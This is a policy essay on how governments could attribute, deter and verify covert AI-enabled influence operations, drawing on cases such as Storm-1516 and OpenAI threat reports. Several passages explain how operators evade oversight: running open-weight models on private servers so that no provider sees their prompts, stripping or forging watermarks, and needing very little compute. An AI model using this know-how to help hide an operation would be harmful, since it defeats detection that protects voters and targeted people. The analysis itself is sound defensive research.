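When investigators have "high confidence", they have usually weighed two things, how likely a government was to be responsible before they saw the evidence, and how much better the evidence fits that government than anyone else. The second quantity is the likelihood ratio. Suppose investigators think at first that there is a 30% chance that state A ran a campaign, so the odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. They then find a pattern of posting that occurs in 80% of A's campaigns and 10% of everyone else's. The pattern is 8 times likelier if A is responsible, so they multiply the odds by 8:

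0.43 × 8 ≈ 3.4, which is a probability of 3.4/4.4 ≈ 77%

Now suppose other operators have learned to copy A's habits, and the pattern appears in about 27% of their campaigns. The ratio falls to 3, the odds to about 1.3 and the investigators' confidence to 56%. The same evidence is now weaker because somebody else could have planted it.

Whether 77% confidence is enough to accuse A depends on how harmful a mistake would be. A government that considers a false accusation twice as harmful as a correct one is useful should accuse A only if its confidence is above two-thirds, so it would do so at 77% but not at 56%.

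The starting estimate also matters. If the investigators had started at 10%, the original evidence would have raised their estimate only to 47%. Researchers had good reason to start much higher with the Talarico video because Storm-1516 had made a similar accusation against Walz.

Agreement among experts can be misleading when they rely on the same evidence. If three research groups each found separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, together they would raise confidence in the attribution from 30% to 92%. If all three looked at the same posts, confidence should rise only to about 56%. Graphika, Clemson and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue agreed about the Talarico video, but they probably relied on much of the same public material. Linvill's evidence is the most valuable because an impostor could copy the Walz video in an afternoon, but would have trouble acquiring accounts that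 had shared Storm-1516's earlier material.

### When several governments could be responsible

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky's model of deterrence with imperfect attribution, in which a natural suspect can give cover to others, adds the attackers' choices to this calculation. Each potential attacker knows privately how much it would gain from an attack, and weighs that gain against how much attacking would raise its chance of suffering retaliation. The defender combines its evidence with its view of how aggressive each suspect is, and can mistake a harmless event for an attack.

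One government's campaigns can make it harder to punish another's. Suppose there are two suspects, A and B, and that when either runs a campaign, the evidence implicates the right one 60% of the time, the other 20% of the time and nobody 20% of the time. If A and B are equally active, evidence against B makes B's guilt 75% likely, and a defender who requires 70% will punish B. If A becomes more active and runs 80% of all campaigns, the same evidence makes B's guilt only 43% likely. The defender then holds back, and B can run campaigns with little risk without changing its methods. Russia may be giving other governments such cover in American elections, since investigators who see a fake attack on a Democrat are likely to think of Russia first.

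In the model, better attribution can weaken deterrence. Suppose again that A and B are equally active, and that further investigation sorts the cases against B into two equal groups, one in which B is 95% likely to be guilty and one in which it is 55% likely. The defender now punishes B only in the first group. The chance that B is punished for its own campaign falls from 60% to 38%, and the chance that it is punished for one of A's falls from 20% to 2%. The defender wrongly punishes B far less often, but the difference between the two chances, which is what deters B, shrinks from 40 percentage points to 36.

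In the model, deterrence does grow stronger if the defender has fewer false alarms, or if it finds no culprit when it would once have blamed the wrong one. It also grows stronger if the defender can commit in advance to a rule for retaliating, because one that decides case by case will always be tempted to wait for more certainty. The best rule may still let some ambiguous cases pass.

The model assumes that the defender wants to punish the guilty party and is unsure only who that is. In the Talarico case, the intelligence agencies had briefed Congress about Russia and researchers had published their evidence, so uncertainty probably explains little of the executive branch's silence.

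### What AI changes in the evidence

Before AI, operators often gave themselves away through language errors. Russian trolls left out articles, for example, because Russian has none. A chatbot can remove such errors, and it can just as easily add errors typical of another country's speakers. These errors were never strong evidence, since a careful impostor could also have faked them, but investigators have lost an easy way to start. AI also lets operators write new text for every account, so investigators have fewer copied phrases to use in grouping accounts.

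Flaws in AI-made video show that software made a clip but not who used it, and they are likely to disappear as the software improves. In the Talarico clips, for example, Lead Stories noticed that the man's lips did not quite match the sound and that his body was unusually still.

However, operators with better writing tools can still reuse the same accounts and formats. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *An old dog with no new tricks* (2026) found that Matryoshka, an operation that targeted German regional elections, had weaknesses that could help researchers detect it in later elections.

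On the other hand, AI creates a new kind of record. A commercial chatbot's provider receives its users' prompts, drafts, working language, login details and often payment information. It may also see instructions and internal documents that no platform would receive, such as the reports that the Dark Clark operators wrote for their superior. Evidence like this can be much stronger than a posting pattern. If it were 20 times more likely to appear when state A was responsible than when it was not, it would raise the confidence in the earlier example from 30% to about 90%.

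Such records still may not identify the agency behind a campaign, as OpenAI found with Dark Clark. Outsiders also cannot check most of what the records contain, because the company cannot publish customers' conversations in full. An accused government can dismiss the findings as an American company's story. The Brennan Center points out that companies look for influence operations only if they choose to.

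The most capable operators can avoid leaving these records. The US Treasury said in its 2024 announcement that the Center for Geopolitical Expertise had used GRU money to build its own server for AI tools, to avoid foreign hosting companies that would block it. If an organisation runs an open-weight model on its own server, no outside company sees its prompts. AI has therefore probably made careless operators and cheap contractors easier to trace, but well-funded state agencies harder to trace.

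### Penalties and their record

Once investigators have named a government, its target can choose among several penalties. The table gives a prominent case of each.

| Penalty | Case | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | American officials attributed the fake Walz video to Russia in October 2024 | Storm-1516 made a similar accusation against Talarico two years later |
| Sanctions | The United States sanctioned Storm-1516's sponsor in 2024, and the EU sanctioned Dougan and others in 2025 | The operation continued in Germany, the Baltic states and the United States |
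| Indictments | American prosecutors charged 13 Russians and three companies, including the Internet Research Agency, a troll farm, in 2018 | No Russian defendant stood trial |
| Account removals | X suspended the accounts that posted the Talarico video | Copies stayed online |
| Retaliation in kind | The US military cut off the Internet Research Agency's internet access during the 2018 midterms | People linked to the agency targeted American readers again in 2020 |

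Storm-1516 is the clearest test of these penalties because it has faced most of them. In December 2025 the German government also summoned the Russian ambassador over interference in that year's federal election. Hock reports that in 2026 the operation tried to stir up voters before two German state elections. DFRLab reports that Storm-1516 ran campaigns against the Baltic states between 30 July and 17 August, and the Texas video followed in October.

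After the penalties, the group targeted a Senate race again, using an accusation that officials had already exposed once. A penalty that worked well should have produced at least a visible pause or a shift to less provocative targets. The penalties may still have had some effect, since the operation might otherwise have done more.

The penalties were probably too small, and fell on people who could bear them. A man who lives in Moscow on Russian money loses little from an EU asset freeze, since he may have no assets for the EU to freeze. If the chance of discovery is 10%, as in the chain of five steps, deterring a campaign worth 2 would take a penalty of 20. The Russian state also had no reason to think that relief from sanctions depended on stopping Storm-1516, because sanctions imposed mainly over a war are tightened or eased as the war changes. Landay notes that Trump had eased sanctions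 on Russia in the weeks before the Talarico video, while pressing Ukraine to end its fight.

Penalties have worked better on people the penalising government can reach. In September 2024 American prosecutors charged two employees of RT, a Russian state broadcaster, with secretly paying nearly $10 million to a company in Tennessee that published videos by right-wing American influencers. The company closed within days. The RT employees remained free, but Russia lost its investment and an audience that would take time to rebuild.

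Removing accounts has a similar effect on a smaller scale. Whoever posted the Talarico video had prepared the account a month beforehand and lost it after about a day. But the account had already reached its audience, so losing it was a small penalty, and AI makes the next persona easier to prepare. Removing an account is most useful before the campaign spreads, but that again depends on somebody noticing it soon enough.

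When two governments have exchanged promises, the obvious penalty for a violation is for the other side to resume its own campaigns, but this has a serious drawback because it can obscure who broke the promise first. If the United States answered a Russian violation with fake accounts of its own, observers who had not seen the first violation would see only an American one, and Moscow could present its next campaign as the retaliation. Openly suspending some other benefit avoids this confusion. The 1987 threat to stop cooperating on AIDS research and the 2015 threat of sanctions on Chinese companies were both of this kind. Behaviour changed shortly after each, though neither threat fully explains the change.

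## Checking that a state is keeping its word

Attribution tries to identify who was behind a visible act, such as the Talarico video, while verification has to give confidence that no hidden act is taking place. If a government accepts a rival's promise and then sees nothing for months, the rival may have stopped its covert campaigns or may be hiding them well. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that make one party more confident that another is following the rules, usually by detecting violations.

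Silence is reassuring only if the checks would probably have caught a violation. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is cheating. Its checks would catch one cheat in five, and they find nothing. The chance that the rival is cheating falls only to about 26%:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 26%

If the checks would have caught nine cheats in ten, the same silence would lower the estimate to about 4%.

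### What inspectors would also learn

The obvious way to improve the checks is to let the other side inspect. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because this openness is dangerous. In their model, a state can admit monitors or keep them out. The monitors must see enough that they would probably catch cheating, but not so much that their own government would rather exploit the information, for example by attacking the inspected state, than keep the deal. If catching cheating requires more access than the inspected state can safely allow, the two states cannot reach a deal, even if both would be better off with one.

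A state may not need access if its own intelligence gathering is good enough. Between the world wars, the naval powers agreed to limit their largest warships because spies could watch shipyards, but they failed to agree on comprehensive limits, which would have required inspections. France insisted on inspections because it feared German rearmament, and Britain resisted them because they might reveal its weaknesses. In the model, if openness carried no danger, two states could always find a deal without perfect monitoring.

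The danger depends largely on what else inspectors would find at the same sites. Coe and Vaynman expect it to be greater in closed states and at facilities that help keep a regime in power. Influence work often happens in such places. The ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement described about 300 operators in one province and similar teams in others. Their "cyber special operations" targeted critics inside China as well as exiles and foreign politicians. An inspector checking whether one team had stopped smearing Japan's prime minister would also see how the police pursue dissidents at home. An American unit that ran covert accounts in the Middle East would be just as reluctant to show its files to Chinese inspectors.

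### Tools with too many ordinary uses

Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) extends this argument to the technology itself. They examined 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry them, and assessed how easily outsiders can tell each one's military uses from its civilian ones and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. The table shows an example of each combination.

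| | Narrow range of uses | Wide range of uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: the superpowers agreed on limits without inspections | Warships: states agreed on limits and relied on their own intelligence |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear material: states accepted intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite and cyber weapons: negotiators reached no agreement |

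Inspectors need more access to spot a violation when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used. Technologies with both problems fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone". In the 1970s and 1980s, the superpowers repeatedly failed to ban anti-satellite weapons, partly because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. American officials thought only inspections could verify a ban, but feared what Soviet inspectors would learn about other American systems.

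The only agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspections. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) recounts that the Soviet Union, while a party to the convention, kept a weapons programme secret until defectors exposed it. The United States later rejected a proposed verification method, citing the need to protect proprietary information.

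Influence operations were not among the 24 technologies, and only five of those fell in the dead zone, so the record is small. But the reasoning applies even more clearly to influence work than to satellites. An operation needs language models, social media accounts, and people who can write and translate, and so do newspapers, marketing firms and tourist boards. An inspector who found forty Spanish-speaking writers and a server running a Chinese open-weight model would not know whether the writers were impersonating Ecuadorians or promoting tourism in Hainan.

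For AI, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states focus on managing behaviour instead of limiting capabilities, and accept that they can respond only after the damage is done. This suits influence operations in one respect, because part of every campaign is exposed to its target. Unlike a missile, which can serve its purpose while hidden in a silo for decades, a fake persona achieves nothing until somebody reads its posts. A campaign of private messages, however, exposes very little.

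### How little computing a campaign needs

Much of the research on verifying AI agreements focuses on computing power, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that are hard to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) outlines six ways to check how states use such chips, from security features inside the chips to interviews with staff. These proposals cover activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, which is far more computing power than an influence operation needs.

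Consider an operation with 10,000 fake accounts that each post 20 times a day. If a post is 100 tokens long, or about 75 words, the operation writes

10,000 × 20 × 100 = 20 million tokens a day.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that a model like GPT-4o needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations to write one token. That assumes two operations for each active parameter, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and 100 billion active parameters, which Epoch considers a high guess. Over a year the operation would use

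2 × 10⁷ × 2 × 10¹¹ × 365 ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹ operations.

A large training run of 10²⁶ operations takes nearly 70,000 times as much computing as writing the posts. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and Epoch assumes that chips serving users achieve about 10% of their maximum. At that rate, half of one H100 could write all the posts. It would use about 12 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day, less than half of what an average American household uses. At Epoch's price of $2 an hour, renting a whole H100 would cost about $17,500 a year.

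The estimate leaves out images, video, discarded drafts and all the text the model processes as input. Processing input could easily take more computing power than generating posts, because arguing convincingly requires the model to process the thread and the persona's earlier posts. Epoch estimates that a query with 10,000 tokens of input uses about 2.5 watt-hours, compared with 0.3 for a short question. If the model processed 10,000 tokens of input before every post, the operation would need roughly 20 H100s.

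An operator can also use a much smaller model. The security company Recorded Future (2025) found that CopyCop, a Russian influence network, runs its own models and probably writes articles with two uncensored versions of Llama-3-8b, an open-weight Meta model with 8 billion parameters. A model that size would need about a twelfth as much computing per token.

| Use | H100 chips needed |
|---|---|
| Writing the posts with an 8-billion-parameter model | 0.04 |
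| Writing the posts with a GPT-4o-sized model | 0.5 |
| Writing the posts and reading 10,000 tokens before each | About 20 |
| Smallest site that satellites reliably find | About 10,000 |

The last figure comes from Koopmanschap and Barten (2026). *How to Catch a GPU* argues that finding hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail as sites get smaller. Sales records are too incomplete to solve this problem when the operation needs only between one and twenty chips. Of about 20 million leading AI chips worldwide, researchers could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them, and hundreds of thousands or more have no known owner.

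Most of the checks that Baker and colleagues propose would also fail at this scale. The power used by a few chips generating propaganda would fall within the margin of error of a data centre's power meters. Devices that record everything a chip does might detect it, but governments would have to fit them to every capable chip, including those in gaming computers, which can run small models. Limits on training would not help, because suitable models already exist. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a model trained on 10,000 to 100,000 chips can run on a few, and that a state may be unable to prove it has deleted every copy.

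### Declarations and inspections

Since governments cannot monitor the computing, they would have to monitor the people, accounts and money. The simplest check is a declaration in which each government lists the units and contractors it employs to address audiences in the other country, the accounts they run and perhaps the AI models they use. Only the declaring government has to consent, although its contractors may object to publishing their client lists.

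A declaration cannot show that it lists every team. Its main use is to make later accusations easier to prove. If investigators found an undeclared team, the omission would itself be a violation, so they would not have to establish what the team had posted or whether the posts were deceptive. American law works this way for firms that represent foreign governments, which is how journalists learned who had paid for the Hanover Institute. Declaring AI models would add little, because even the largest open-weight models take up only about a terabyte. A government could truthfully list the models on its office servers while a contractor kept another copy on a portable drive.

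Inspectors could check a declaration against payrolls, contracts and server rentals. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a strong formal precedent. According to Wasil and colleagues, a member that suspects another can ask for an inspection at 12 hours' notice, and the accused state may not refuse it. Such inspections would be less effective against influence operations, because people who run fake accounts can switch to working from home much faster than a state can move a chemical plant. Even if inspectors copied the hard drives, they would have no central log of what users asked an open-weight model. Financial records would be more useful because they are harder to rewrite in 12 hours, but a security service would consider them among its most sensitive documents.

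The inspected government would have to consent, and could later withdraw its consent for unrelated reasons. Russia stopped American inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in August 2022. It suspended the treaty itself six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine.

### AI companies' usage records

AI companies have used records of what their customers type to expose operations that relied on AI for only part of their work. The operators of the self-described think tank that OpenAI traced to Russia used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts, and OpenAI found that its models had not written the articles on the think tank's website. The posts still led investigators to the site, the copied academic work on it and a group of Telegram channels. The operators had used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia.

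The records can also show that a campaign went ahead without the company's help. About two weeks after ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign against Japan's prime minister, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same operation. OpenAI then found matching hashtags and cartoons online. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another group whose work reports, which it asked ChatGPT to edit, revealed how it thought about keeping its activities secure.

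A rival could rely on such records only if the AI company agreed to search them and share what it found, and its home government allowed this. Customers' privacy would limit how much the company could hand over. The records would also reassure only one side. American companies can tell Washington something about Chinese operators, but Beijing would not trust an American company to report on the CIA, and American agencies have no need to use Chinese chatbots.

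Open-weight models weaken this check more than any other, because the companies have nothing to search when a government runs the model itself. The Chinese user's reports mentioned two such models, DeepSeek and Qwen. Other operators have been careless with commercial chatbots, partly because exposure has had few consequences for them. If an agreement made the consequences serious, a government could order its staff to stop using foreign AI. The companies would therefore probably find less under an agreement than they have so far.

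### Marks that identify AI-made content

AI companies could mark what their models produce. A mark can be a label attached to a file, recording which software made it, or a pattern in the content itself that people do not notice but software can detect.

One common way to watermark text is to secretly split the vocabulary in two before the model picks each token (a word or part of a word) and make the model favour one half. In ordinary writing, about 50 of every 100 tokens would fall in the favoured half by chance. Suppose watermarked text averages 65. A score of 65 in a single 100-token post is weak evidence, because about one ordinary post in 570 would score at least as high. A platform that checked 100 million human posts a day at that threshold would wrongly flag about 175,000 of them. Evidence from an account's whole output is much stronger. Over 20 posts, or 2,000 tokens, ordinary text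 would average 1,000 and rarely exceed 1,070, while watermarked text would average 1,300.

A watermark shows that a particular company's model wrote a text, but not who asked for it or whether that person was hiding a government's role. Millions of ordinary people use AI to write posts. Watermarks would therefore be most useful for checking a promise not to let AI pose as a human, though investigators would still have to trace the account to a government. Companies would have to agree to add watermarks, and platforms would have to agree to look for them. Both governments would also need access to the detection software, but an operator could use it to test whether rewriting had removed a watermark.

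Anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch off the marking because they control how the model chooses words. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), nobody can recall or patch an open-weight model after its release, and users can strip or forge the data that records where content came from. Forgery is a particular problem for an agreement between two rivals. If Chinese companies' marks counted as evidence against China, a third government could produce its propaganda with a Chinese chatbot and leave the mark in. The absence of a mark would not show whether China was involved.

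### Platform data

Open-weight models weaken platform data less than they weaken any other check, because a platform can detect that one device controls fifty accounts, whatever software wrote their posts.

Randomly sampling accounts would rarely be enough. If 10,000 fake accounts were hidden among 100 million real ones, a random sample of 10,000 would contain one fake on average and would have a 37% chance of containing none. An auditor would also have to recognise any fake in the sample. Investigators would do better to start from a suspicious pattern and trace the accounts linked to it, which requires continuous access to the platform's internal data.

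Checking for violations would not always require the suspected government's consent. Many of the platforms a foreign campaign would use to reach Americans are American, and China controls its own, so each government could often look for violations on its own side's platforms. This resembles the naval treaties, in which each power relied on its own observation. The platforms would have to cooperate or face a legal order, and privacy law would restrict what they could pass to the rival government as proof.

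Coverage would still be incomplete, because a large platform might remove its share of a campaign without ever seeing the rest. The Chinese user told ChatGPT that the operations ran on more than 300 foreign platforms. One unit counted over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western sites, and fewer than 150 of the posts had received over 300 shares or comments. The user also reported that within days platforms had taken down almost 200 of the accounts attacking Japan's prime minister. Such removals protect readers, but a platform that acts before investigating may lose the chance to learn who was responsible.

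### Intelligence gathering

Intelligence agencies can recruit insiders, intercept messages and break into computers without the other government's consent. They can also discover what the other checks miss, such as an order to start a campaign. Human sources have often exposed secret weapons programmes. Iraq hid much of its biological weapons programme until a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein defected, and an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002.

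The more people know, the more likely it is that somebody will talk. Suppose each person has a 0.1% chance a year of giving the other side usable evidence, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 26% with 300 people and 1% with ten. Baker and colleagues similarly expect checks that rely on personnel to work poorly for small AI deployments, because few people have to be involved.

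Open-weight models let a government run an operation with fewer staff and without outside suppliers, though a spy inside the office could still see it. So far the change is incomplete, as the Chinese operation used AI for monitoring, translation and writing but still employed hundreds of people. A government that wanted secrecy more than volume could use AI to cut that number.

Intelligence is hard to use as proof because agencies protect their sources, and they may fill gaps in what they know with suspicion. In 2002, American analysts concluded that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. Coe and Vaynman explain that the analysts relied almost entirely on presumption. Iraq had hidden its activities so well in the past that the lack of direct evidence did not surprise the analysts.

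### The case for incomplete checks

None of these checks could show that a government had given up covert AI-enabled influence operations. But a check that misses most violations may still be useful, because even a modest chance of being caught can deter a government that cares about long-term consequences.

Suppose each of three independent checks has a 10% chance of catching a violation in a given year and a 2% chance of falsely implicating an innocent government. Together they would catch about 27% of violations and raise a false alarm in about 6% of years. The gap between these two rates is what deters a government, and it would grow from 8 percentage points with one check to 21 with all three. With the payoffs and the discount factor of 0.9 from the repeated game, deterring cheating would require a gap of about 13 points with one check and about 17 with three. The promise would therefore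 be believable only with more than one check, and all three would be enough.

Checks also reduce what a government can gain by breaking its promise. To avoid detection, it might have to give up the best commercial models, use fewer staff and stay off the largest platforms, and each of these precautions would make its campaign less effective.

This argument assumes that the three checks are independent, and they may not be. AI companies' records and the marks on AI-made content both depend on the operator using a commercial model, so running an open-weight model defeats both. If the third check were platform data, a careful government would face a 10% chance of discovery instead of 27%, and the promise would fail again. Baker and colleagues point out more generally that a cheat will choose the route least likely to be discovered. Negotiators would therefore gain more by combining checks that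 rely on different mistakes. Platform data can catch careless handling of accounts, financial records can catch payments to contractors, and intelligence can come from a disloyal employee. A government can avoid all three mistakes at once, but this is difficult if its campaign is large.

Even checks that deter cheating would provide little reassurance. A government that initially saw a 30% chance that its rival was cheating should still put the chance at about 25% after a year in which the combined checks found nothing. Its confidence would have to come mainly from believing that the rival valued the agreement too much to risk losing it. That may be enough for two governments that trade heavily and expect to continue. It is much weaker protection for an exile whom ten people with a single chip could target through private messages.

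## Which narrower agreements could hold

None of the narrower promises that governments and analysts have suggested would do much for that exile, but some would be easier to keep than a general ban on AI in influence operations. Four tests help to compare them: whether both governments can tell forbidden from permitted conduct, whether they have a fair chance of discovering a breach, whether each gains more from the other's restraint than it gives up, and whether the agreement remains worth keeping despite occasional cheating.

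The last test depends mostly on how much a government loses by complying. In the example of Russia's offer, giving up democracy promotion might be worthwhile only if the chance of Russian compliance were above two-thirds. If a government loses only a tenth as much by complying as it would gain from its rival's compliance, any chance above 10% that the rival complies is enough.

### Why a general ban fails

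A ban on all use of AI for foreign influence would cover even a press attaché who uses AI to shorten a statement. Limiting the ban to "interference" would still leave its scope unclear. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Foreign Influence and Democratic Governance* cites a definition in which influence is unwelcome but legal, while interference is unwelcome, covert and coercive. Most fake-account campaigns are covert but arguably not coercive, so they fall between the two.

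A breach would be hard to discover because an operation needs so little computing. Baker and colleagues add that checking the AI products a country offers to the public would not reveal private deployments such as "large AI disinformation farms". A closed government would also have to give up a tool that works better against open societies than against itself. Since each side would miss most of the other's breaches, each could easily come to believe it was the only one complying.

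### Leaving voting systems and counts alone

States have come closest to agreement on protecting the technical infrastructure of elections. The Dutch government proposed this protection, and UN norm (f) covers sabotage of voting systems. RAND's *Competition and Restraint in Cyberspace* recommends that the United States seek informal commitments from other powers. But one prohibition it suggests, on "direct interference in or manipulation of electoral and political processes", is broad enough to restart the argument about propaganda.

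A government that changes a vote total or deletes names from an electoral roll has clearly violated a ban on tampering with election systems. The tampering may also leave evidence in computer logs or cause a mismatch between electronic totals and paper ballots. Countries with the weakest election systems will have the poorest evidence. The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, a group of experts, notes in its *Call to Protect Electoral Infrastructure* that many countries publish their electoral rolls online, and that some use voting machines in remote areas where the operators do not fully understand the risks.

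China would gain little from a promise about elections, but it would also give up little by keeping this one. Occasional cheating would not necessarily ruin the agreement, because a country with paper ballots can recount them.

The promise would hardly limit AI-enabled influence operations. Russia could have kept it while Storm-1516 smeared Talarico. However, a falsified count can decide an election outright, which few persuasion campaigns can do. Negotiators could also extend the promise to cover false voting instructions and faked evidence of fraud, such as the 2024 video of destroyed ballots in Pennsylvania. Election officials can usually disprove such material quickly.

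### Not impersonating leaders or commanders

In March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, a video on a Ukrainian news site seemed to show President Volodymyr Zelenskyy telling Ukrainians to surrender. His office, which had warned of such fakes before the war, immediately disowned the video. In *Deepfakes and International Conflict*, Byman, Gao and colleagues (2023) expect more fake orders, and also cases where soldiers who have learned to distrust videos ignore a genuine one.

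"Deepfakes and International Conflict", a Brookings paper, suggests that democracies adopt a code of conduct for their own use of deepfakes. It also proposes a "Deepfakes Equities Process", in which officials from many American agencies would review each planned use of a deepfake against a high-profile target. A promise between rivals not to fake each other's leaders or commanders would go further, but it is still only an idea among analysts.

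The line is fairly clear if the promise covers governments and the people they pay but excludes private satire. The promise should apply at all times, because a fake can start a crisis. Byman and colleagues recount that several Gulf states began their confrontation with Qatar in 2017 after hackers spread invented quotations from its emir.

Both sides would gain from an agreement not to fake orders from each other's commanders, especially if they have nuclear weapons. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) warns that AI can shorten the time leaders have to decide and make it harder to tell a technical fault from manipulated information or a deliberate attack. A government that faked a rival commander's order would also bear the consequences of whatever the rival's forces did next.

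The promise would be weakest in wartime, when a fake order could win a battle. Byman and colleagues argue that security officials in democracies would also have strong incentives to use such fakes. They estimated in 2023 that the necessary hardware might cost no more than $10,000, so a third party could easily make a fake and leave the two rivals to blame each other.

Negotiators could answer the first problem by limiting the promise to countries that are not at war with each other. They would lose little, because a fake could start a war only between countries at peace. Codes and call-backs could address the second problem by letting officials confirm a message, whoever might have faked it. A government that broke the promise would also risk its own credibility, because people who had caught it faking a rival's voice would have reason to doubt its genuine recordings. In *Should Democratic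 Governments Use Deepfakes?*, Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian (2024) urge democracies to weigh this risk.

### Disclosing state-run AI accounts

The Washington think tank CNAS (2020) discussed a norm against deception that would, for example, forbid Russia from inventing American personas to influence an election. Modern Diplomacy's *Countering AI-Driven Disinformation*, by a cadet at the US Air Force Academy, proposes a treaty requiring a standard label on all AI-made or AI-altered content meant for the public. Countries would punish officials and contractors who left the label off, and would use sanctions or tariffs to press other countries to do the same.

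A label on all AI content, like a ban on AI itself, would cover a translated weather warning but not a lie typed by an employee. A better rule would require accounts addressing people in the other country to name the government behind them if that government, or anyone it paid, used AI to run them.

A rule requiring labels on AI accounts would amount to a ban on covert ones, because a fake local persona is useless once it is labelled. The governments that most want such accounts would break the rule. It could even help them, because readers used to seeing labels might assume that an unlabelled account belonged to an ordinary person.

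An advantage of a labelling rule is that a missing label would itself be a violation, as an undeclared team would be under a system of declarations. Investigators would still have to trace the account to a government. Personal penalties would add little, since few governments would punish officials for following secret orders. The rule would work best among democracies with disclosure laws and a free press, but those states are not the rivals that worry one another most.

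### A channel for asking about suspected operations

In talks between their governments in 1988, Soviet and American delegates proposed an early-warning channel for false stories. Today, one government could use such a channel to send another the posts or clips it suspects and ask for an explanation, a correction or the removal of the accounts.

A communication channel forbids nothing, so both sides could accept one without agreeing on what counts as interference. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, favour a similar starting point for American and Chinese talks on AI. They want the two governments to share information in parallel, with neither making its conduct conditional on a concession from the other. Their initial list of topics does not include influence operations.

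A government asked about an influence operation it was running would probably deny it, and the question might reveal how much the accuser knew. Established hotlines face similar problems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Securing the Signal* (2025), a study of crisis channels between nuclear powers, lists refusal to respond and use for coercion among the threats, along with cyberattacks and deepfakes.

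The channel would mainly help innocent governments, which could deny running a campaign and support the denial by closing the accounts or handing over payment records. In the repeated game, with the original payoffs and δ at 0.9, a rival must catch 31% of violations if the false alarm rate is 10%. If the channel cleared up half of the false alarms, the rate would fall to 5% and the rival would need to catch 21%.

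Suppose the rival catches 30% of violations, and the deal fails unless accused governments have a channel for responding to accusations. Guilty governments might use the channel to convince the rival they are innocent in a fifth of those cases, which would lower the share caught to 24%, but the deal would hold. These numbers are illustrative, and the channel would do harm if it helped guilty governments much more often than innocent ones.

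Each end of the channel would also need staff who could find out who ran an account. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the Americans sent technical experts to a US–China meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. To protect its sources, a government could limit its questions to material that was already public.

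### Knake's plan and the ban on assassination

Knake, then at the Council on Foreign Relations, proposed in 2020 that the United States begin alone. This is an analyst's plan, and it has four main steps:

1. The president amends Executive Order 12333, which governs American intelligence agencies, to forbid them to interfere in foreign elections.
2. Congress bars the agencies from spending money on such interference.
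3. The State Department asks democracies including Brazil, India, Indonesia and European allies to make the same promise.
4. The coalition opens talks with Russia and sanctions countries that continue to interfere covertly.

The United States could still openly support foreign parties and governments. Knake argues that the United States would gain from the norm because it is among the countries most exposed to interference.

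The same order already contains a short ban on assassination, whose history shows how little a short ban may restrain a government. In 1975 a Senate committee led by Frank Church investigated CIA plots against foreign leaders and recommended a detailed law. According to *Death by Reinterpretation* (Trenta, 2021), the proposed law covered failed attempts, proxies, and leaders of insurgent groups and political parties, with exceptions for declared wars and hostilities under the War Powers Resolution. President Gerald Ford's administration headed off the law with a 1976 executive order that banned "political assassination" in one sentence. The administration deliberately kept the wording vague to avoid constraining later presidents.

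Jimmy Carter dropped the word "political" from the US ban on "political assassination" in 1978, and Ronald Reagan's Executive Order 12333 kept the ban in 1981. The Congressional Research Service's *Assassination Ban and E.O. 12333* (2002) found that none of the three executive orders imposing the ban defined assassination.

Government lawyers interpreted the American ban on assassination narrowly. Just Security's *Khamenei’s Killing and the Perilous Death of the Assassination Ban* describes how, when American aircraft bombed Muammar Qaddafi's compound in 1986, officials argued that they had targeted a command centre in self-defence. They had prepared a statement that would have described Qaddafi's death as a stroke of luck. The Department of the Army's *Executive Order 12333 and Assassination* (1989) noted that the order did not explain the ban's "meaning or application", and concluded that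 the ban did not cover force against a legitimate wartime target, even if the force was clandestine. Lawyers later decided that the CIA could help coup plotters unless it explicitly knew that they meant to kill a leader.

On 28 February 2026, Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in a strike for which the United States reportedly supplied his location. Usher (2026) points out in *Killing Khamenei* that the US executive order banning assassination also forbids indirect participation, and that Washington has offered no legal theory for its role. Other lawyers consider Khamenei a lawful target.

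The ban did have some effect, because for decades officials tried to avoid appearing to break it. But an undefined ban on election interference would invite the same reinterpretations. Lawyers could call a covert campaign a defence against Russian meddling, say that it concerned corruption and affected the vote only incidentally, or claim that nobody had told them how a contractor would do the work. The United States could also pass its research to an ally that ran the campaign.

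Because of this history, Knake wants a definition, with detailed guidance from the director of national intelligence. That would still let the executive branch interpret the limits on its own conduct. Congress would do better to put the definition in the spending law and list the forbidden acts, such as running accounts under false identities or secretly paying news outlets.

The ban would cover only election interference by intelligence agencies, so it would not have stopped the CIA's campaign on Chinese social media or the military's fake accounts in the Philippines, the Middle East and Central Asia.

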